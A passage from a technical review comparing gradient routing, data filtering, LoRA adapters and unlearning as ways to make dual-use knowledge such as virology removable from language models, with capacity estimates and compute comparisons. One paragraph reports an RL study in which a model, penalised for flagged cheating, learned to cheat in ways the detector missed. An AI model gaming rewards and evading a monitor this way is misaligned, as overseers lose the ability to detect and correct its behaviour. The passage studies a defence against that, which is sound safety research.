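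The other likely reason is that the core can come to depend on modules that are often on. If every neuron contributed equally to what the model learns from unlabelled general text, four modules of the usual width would hold 40/140 of it, or 29%, and ablating them would delete that share. Four modules of 1.25% width would hold only 5%. The real shares are probably lower, because the core is also trained alone on most of the labelled general text.

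With about 61 neurons per layer in each module, the ablated model had a general ratio of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a filtered model trained with the same missing labels. So modules this small can be enough for a developer who only wants to delete the domain. They may not be enough for a lab that wants to use the domain, because Roland and colleagues tested only the version with every module removed.

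### How much can a module hold?

A rough calculation can show whether a module has enough room for its domain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and calculated from their accuracy how many bits of factual information they must have stored. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and a birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits. With enough training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one such date would take up about eight parameters.

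At that rate, one module of the 800-million-parameter GRAM model could hold

49.2 million parameters × 2 bits = 98 million bits

Each domain had about 40 million tokens of text, so this is about 2.5 bits per token.

Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is less than 0.7 bits per word, or roughly 0.5 bits per token. Virology papers may contain more facts per page than a textbook, but the module would have room for about five times as many as a textbook contains.

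*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a newer estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the module's estimated capacity to 4.4 bits per token.

Several assumptions behind the 2.5 bits are doubtful for GRAM. The most important is that the model sees every fact about 1,000 times, in varied wording. With 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li measured only 1 bit per parameter. The GRAM run went through its virology text about three times, so the model saw a fact that appears in just one paper about three times. The module may have had room for many such facts but too little training to learn them.

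Capacity also depends on the text around the facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures. GRAM's virology module trained on about six general batches for every virology batch. If general text acted like junk for the module, the module's capacity would fall to about 0.06 bits per token, far below the 0.5 that seems necessary for textbooks. This estimate is probably too low, since the core can learn the general text and leave little of it for the module.

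Allen-Zhu and Li also measured whole models, while a module consists only of MLP neurons and depends on the core's attention heads. But parameters that are off most of the time can evidently still store a lot. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much as mixture-of-experts models with the same total number of parameters, even though the mixture-of-experts models used just 8.8% of their parameters for any one input.

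By the same calculation, SGTM's 4.2 million designated parameters could hold 8.4 million bits. Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens, so that is 0.06 bits per token, one fortieth of GRAM's figure. All 254 million of the model's parameters could hold only about 0.14 bits per token of Wikipedia, so even the baseline must have missed most of the facts.

SGTM's complete model was very poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85% before ablation. This may be partly because too few parameters were set aside for biology. Strict masking is the other obvious possible cause. GRAM's story model still had a ratio of 0.88 on kept topics when its core learned nothing from them, which suggests that strict masking alone need not be so damaging. But that result may not apply to biology, because story topics share far more with one another than biology shares with the rest of Wikipedia.

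### What would settle the width?

Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues varied only the number of designated parameters. The closest comparison is between SGTM's standard configuration and the looser one, which has four times as many designated neurons. The looser configuration learned biology much better before ablation, but removal was less thorough, with the penalty on biology after ablation falling from 99% to 88%.

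The extra neurons may explain little of the improvement, because the looser version also let biology text update more of the network. It no longer reserved any of the MLPs' output weights, so if the number of designated heads stayed the same, quadrupling the neurons raised the number of strictly reserved parameters only from 4.2 million to 6.3 million. Ghosal and colleagues' test with 50 and 250 active sinks per article is clearer evidence that reserving too few parameters prevents learning, although they also enlarged the whole pool of sinks.

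GRAM's scaling experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width either. Each module was about a tenth as wide as its MLP at every model size, but embeddings take up much of a small model, so a module's share of all parameters rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 7% in the largest. Assuming 2 bits per parameter, a module's capacity rose from 0.5 to 2.8 bits per token of its domain. The smallest model still stayed close to its filtered counterpart on virology, perhaps because a model that small learns few specialist facts anyway.

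The form of a module seems to matter less than its training. In a model with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues replaced the extra neurons with low-rank adapters, which change an existing weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller ones. With the same number of parameters and the same routing, the results hardly changed.

A direct test would train GRAM models that differ only in module width, for example from 1% to 20% of the core's width. Loss on the module's own domain should stop falling once the module is wide enough. Loss on general text, measured with the module on and off, would show how much the additional width harms general performance. Repeating the test with a narrower core, so that the model's total size stays constant, would show how much greater the harm is when the module's parameters are taken from the core instead of added to it.

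## Is filtering or a later adapter cheaper?

A developer who wants a single model without virology, and has accurate labels, should filter the training data. Routing removes no more of the virology knowledge than filtering does, and general performance is slightly worse. If the developer needs several configurations, one routed run takes far less compute than several filtered runs, but another option is to train one filtered model and add a small adapter for each domain afterwards. Roland and colleagues tested this on dual-use text and found that the adapters came within about one percentage point of GRAM on general performance. GRAM did better when several domains were switched on together and when many labels were missing.

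### Five alternatives

The researchers compared GRAM with five other methods on the children's stories:

- Filtering trains a separate model from scratch for each configuration.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) starts from a model trained only on general stories. The developer freezes that model and trains a small adapter for each removable topic.
- Full fine-tuning starts from the same kind of model, but copies it for each topic and trains all the parameters of the copy.
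- MaxEnt is an unlearning method. It trains the finished all-data baseline to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary on unwanted text, while keeping the loss low on everything else.
- DEMix has a separate MLP, called an expert, for each topic and another for general stories. Only one expert runs at a time, and all of them share the attention heads.

The low-rank adapters are much smaller than the matrices they change. In the 800-million-parameter model from the dual-use experiment, an MLP matrix has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10 million. The adapter's two matrices, 1,600 × 128 and 128 × 6,400, have about 1 million entries in total.

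The table shows compute ratios on the stories.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| LoRA | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.874 | 1.029 | 0.722 | 0.806 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.983 |
| DEMix | 0.248 | 0.183 | 0.257 | 0.302 |

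Filtering used five full training runs, while the other methods had the compute of one. LoRA and full fine-tuning split that compute between the base model and the later tuning, which mixed two parts general text with one part topic text. If the four topics made up a twelfth of the stories, tuning on all of them at that ratio would take about a quarter of the compute. The base model would get three quarters of a normal run, which could explain most of the drop on general stories.

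It would also explain why LoRA seems to remove topics better than filtering does. Neither base model trained on those topics, so LoRA's lower score on them probably comes from a weaker model.

MaxEnt kept general performance high but did not remove the knowledge. After brief fine-tuning, the model was almost as good as the baseline on the targeted topics.

### Why DEMix did so badly

DEMix's general expert trained on about 92% of the stories, so it should have scored much better than 0.248 on the kept topics. Roland and colleagues attribute the low score to a lack of text, which may still be the explanation.

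The averaging may explain DEMix's low score on general stories. Each score is an average over five configurations, one with general knowledge only and four that each add a topic. GRAM can run its core and its alien module together, but DEMix has to choose between the general expert and the alien expert. If the researchers used the topic's expert for general stories in the four configurations with an added topic, the average would be low even with a good general expert. With invented scores of 0.90 for the general expert and 0.08 for each topic expert, the average would be 0.24.

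The sample stories fit this explanation. The general expert continued the story about Samuel in readable sentences, while the expert on deadlines kept repeating "time was running out". The researchers don't say which expert they used for each test, so the explanation remains a guess.

### The LoRA gap nearly closes

On the stories, LoRA was about 10 points behind GRAM in general performance. In the dual-use experiment with 800 million parameters, it was about one point behind (0.947 ± 0.052 compared with 0.959 ± 0.042) but slightly better on the kept domains (0.979 compared with 0.965). LoRA's removal was also harder to undo, since brief fine-tuning on a removed domain brought it to only 0.560, compared with 0.630 for GRAM.

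The gap probably closed because LoRA's tuning took much less of the compute. The target domains were about 1% of the text instead of 8%, and the tuning used equal parts general and domain text. By the same estimate as before, it took about 2.5% of the compute instead of 25%. Model size doesn't explain the change, because GRAM's lead in the scaling experiment on dual-use text was already just 1.4 points at 50 million parameters and stayed between 0.9 and 2.0 points at all seven sizes.

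The gap might therefore reopen for a developer with much more virology text. The researchers also warn that small amounts of domain text and a single pass through it favour low-rank adapters, which may not keep up in longer tuning runs.

Mixing different kinds of text within each update could also widen GRAM's lead. In single runs with 200 million parameters, it helped GRAM on general text, while LoRA's ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.94. At 5 billion parameters, where both methods used mixed updates, GRAM led by only 1.5 points, even though it still trained on extra target-domain text.

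Roland and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract that routing preserved capabilities better than LoRA. They now call LoRA with a well-chosen data mix a strong baseline, and say GRAM's two advantages over it rest on two isolated experiments.

### Several domains at once

One of those experiments switched on all four modules or adapters together. A team protecting a nuclear power plant, for example, might need both cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Neither GRAM nor LoRA had trained with more than one domain's parameters on at a time. Roland and colleagues report these compute ratios for the 800-million-parameter models:

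| Test text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 | 0.829 |
| Lisp code | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.844 |

With all four adapters on, LoRA lost 19 points on general text, three times as much as GRAM. Its cybersecurity ratio was only 7 points higher than with no cybersecurity adapter, because the other adapters interfered with the cybersecurity one.

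The researchers don't know why GRAM combines domains better. One possibility is that LoRA's adapters each learn the same things. Suppose that predicting papers in all four domains requires raising some word's score by 1. The frozen base model can't learn this, so each adapter adds 1, and four adapters together add 4. In GRAM, half of the target-domain batches also update the core. If the core learns 0.8 of the change, each module has to add only 0.2, and the total with all four on is 1.6, which is still too high but much closer to 1.

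The shape of the adapter probably isn't the reason, because ordinary neurons added to a frozen base model with 100 million parameters did about as well as low-rank adapters. But the test covered only one domain at a time, so the two methods could still differ when several domains are turned on together.

Of the 16 possible configurations, 11 include two or more domains. If adding adapters together works badly, a developer could train a separate adapter for each of those 11 combinations. Each domain's text would then go into 8 adapters instead of 1, raising the tuning from about 2.5% to about 20% of a full run. That is practical for 4 domains, but 20 domains have more than a million combinations.

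*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines separately trained parts in another way. It trains each expert alongside the same frozen public model, so that all the experts learn to work with that model. A router then picks a few experts for each token and weights their outputs. The largest model has 37 billion parameters. Adding the experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tasks, and the developer can leave out any expert without retraining. But each expert is as large as the public model's own MLPs, so it takes far more memory than an adapter.

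*AC-LoRA* describes a system for company chatbots that keeps one adapter per restricted dataset. The system selects adapters based on the user's permissions and how closely each dataset matches the question. Selecting only the relevant adapters could avoid some of the interference, but a question that needs all four domains would still need all four adapters.

### When half the labels are missing

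The other experiment used models with 400 million parameters and hid half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so their base models trained on whatever virology it contained. GRAM trained the core and all the modules on it together. Roland and colleagues then removed every module or adapter and measured these ratios:

| Method | General text | Removed domains | Removed domains after brief fine-tuning |
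|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.957 ± 0.016 | 0.600 ± 0.006 | 0.760 ± 0.012 |
| Filtering | 0.986 ± 0.031 | 0.851 ± 0.010 | 0.851 ± 0.010 |
| LoRA | 0.986 ± 0.017 | 0.854 ± 0.013 | 0.857 ± 0.010 |

GRAM lost about three points on general text and removed the domains much more thoroughly. After fine-tuning, its advantage over filtering on the removed domains shrank from 25 points to 9. In the scaling experiment, a correctly filtered model of the same size improved by about as much as GRAM did (0.16), from 0.500 to 0.661, on domains it had never trained on. Learning from the fine-tuning text could therefore account for GRAM's improvement, even if ablation had left no hidden knowledge to recover.

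The model filtered with missing labels didn't improve at all. It had already trained on about 10 million unlabelled tokens from each domain, 20 times as many as the fine-tuning set, so it probably had little left to learn from that set.

The researchers attribute GRAM's result to absorption. A simple calculation shows how unlabelled virology text could train mainly the virology module. Suppose that training on labelled text has already made a virology neuron respond strongly to virology. On an unlabelled virology sentence, its output is 3, while a shared neuron's output is 1. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, so plain gradient descent changes the virology neuron's weight three times as much. That change is then multiplied by an output three times as large, so the virology neuron accounts for nine tenths of the change in the prediction, and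 ablating the module removes that part.

The AdamW optimizer evens out step sizes across parameters. If both weights changed equally, the virology neuron would account for three quarters of the change. Roland and colleagues haven't directly tested whether absorption explains their result.

Labels were removed from the virology papers at random, which makes absorption easier because the unlabelled papers resemble the labelled ones. A real classifier might miss every virology paper written in Portuguese, and the virology module might then respond weakly to those papers.

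Some evidence, though not from pretraining, suggests that routing can tolerate systematic errors. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* used a detector that consistently missed some kinds of cheating. Filtering out the attempts it flagged did not prevent the model from learning to cheat, and penalizing them taught the model to cheat in ways the detector missed. Routing the flagged attempts and then ablating the designated parameters reduced or stopped the cheating.

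### A strange score for perfect labels

In the half-labelled experiment, a reference model trained on data filtered with perfect labels scored 0.92 on general text, lower than all three methods that worked with missing labels. Roland and colleagues think the other models probably benefited from transfer, learning something useful for general text from the unlabelled dual-use text.

Some transfer is likely, because on the children's stories, filtered models that also trained on one removable topic did up to three points better on general stories. But the unlabelled dual-use text was only about 0.5% of the training tokens, and it would have to produce an improvement of almost seven points. On the curve from the earlier worked example, that corresponds to a fall of 0.024 in the average loss. Scientific papers and code, which make up 16% of the general data, resemble the dual-use text most. If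 all the transfer went to them, their loss would have to fall by about 0.15, which is a large improvement from so little text.

The filtered models with 800 million parameters also had perfect labels, and they averaged 0.992. Four of the five kept one dual-use domain, but none trained on more than a quarter of the dual-use text. If transfer accounted for seven points at 400 million parameters, it would have to almost disappear at 800 million.

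The baseline may explain part of the contrast. In the scaling experiment, general ratios rose between 400 million and 800 million parameters, from 0.937 to 0.991 for filtering, from 0.913 to 0.960 for GRAM and from 0.904 to 0.948 for LoRA. All three then fell slightly at 2 billion. Every method's loss is compared with the same baseline at each size, so a slightly weak baseline at 800 million would raise all three ratios.

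Comparing methods at the same size is therefore safer than relying on how far any one score is from 1. Across the seven sizes, filtering beat GRAM on general text by 0.6 to 3.1 points, with an average of 2. Separate scores for web text, code and scientific papers would help test the transfer explanation, because the benefit should be largest for code and papers if that explanation is right.

### Working out the break-even point

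If an ordinary training run costs C, then k filtered models cost kC. Let ρ be the routed model's general compute ratio divided by the filtered model's. If longer training can close the gap, the routed model needs about C/ρ to match filtering, so routing is cheaper when

k > 1/ρ

For GRAM at 800 million parameters, ρ is 0.959/0.992, or about 0.97, so routing takes more compute than filtering for one configuration and less for two. The same holds for SGTM, whose ρ of about 0.85 on Wikipedia puts the break-even point at 1.18 configurations. The original gradient routing method only matched the filtered model at 20% of its training, so it would break even at five configurations.

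The table applies this to a run with a hypothetical cost of $100 million. It uses the dual-use results at 800 million parameters and assumes that labels are accurate and that extra training closes the gaps. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Versions wanted | Filtering | GRAM | Filtered base with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge only | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| General, and one with virology | 200 | 103 | 105 |
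| General, and four with one domain each | 500 | 103 | 105 |
| All 16 combinations | 1,600 | 110 | 122 |

The last row takes into account GRAM's worse performance with all four modules on and LoRA's 11 additional adapters. The difference between GRAM and LoRA in the two middle rows is too small to be reliable.

Roland and colleagues emphasize that GRAM uses a fifth as much compute as filtering when a developer wants five versions. They note that LoRA also needs only one base run, so routing saves very little compute compared with LoRA unless users need combinations of domains.

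LoRA is also less risky. Its base model comes from an ordinary training run, and redoing a bad adapter would take less than 1% of that run's compute, while a routing mistake could spoil the main run. Both methods require the developer to decide before the main run which domains should be removable, because LoRA can't withhold knowledge that the base model already has.

These estimates assume accurate labels. If the labels miss half of the virology, a filtered model will learn much of it, and longer training won't remove it. The developer could use more compute for labelling instead. A classifier with 100 million parameters would need about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs to read 15 trillion tokens once, less than 0.001% of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Even a classifier 100 times larger would use less than 0.1%. Routing is therefore most useful where even a better classifier would miss the dangerous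 text.
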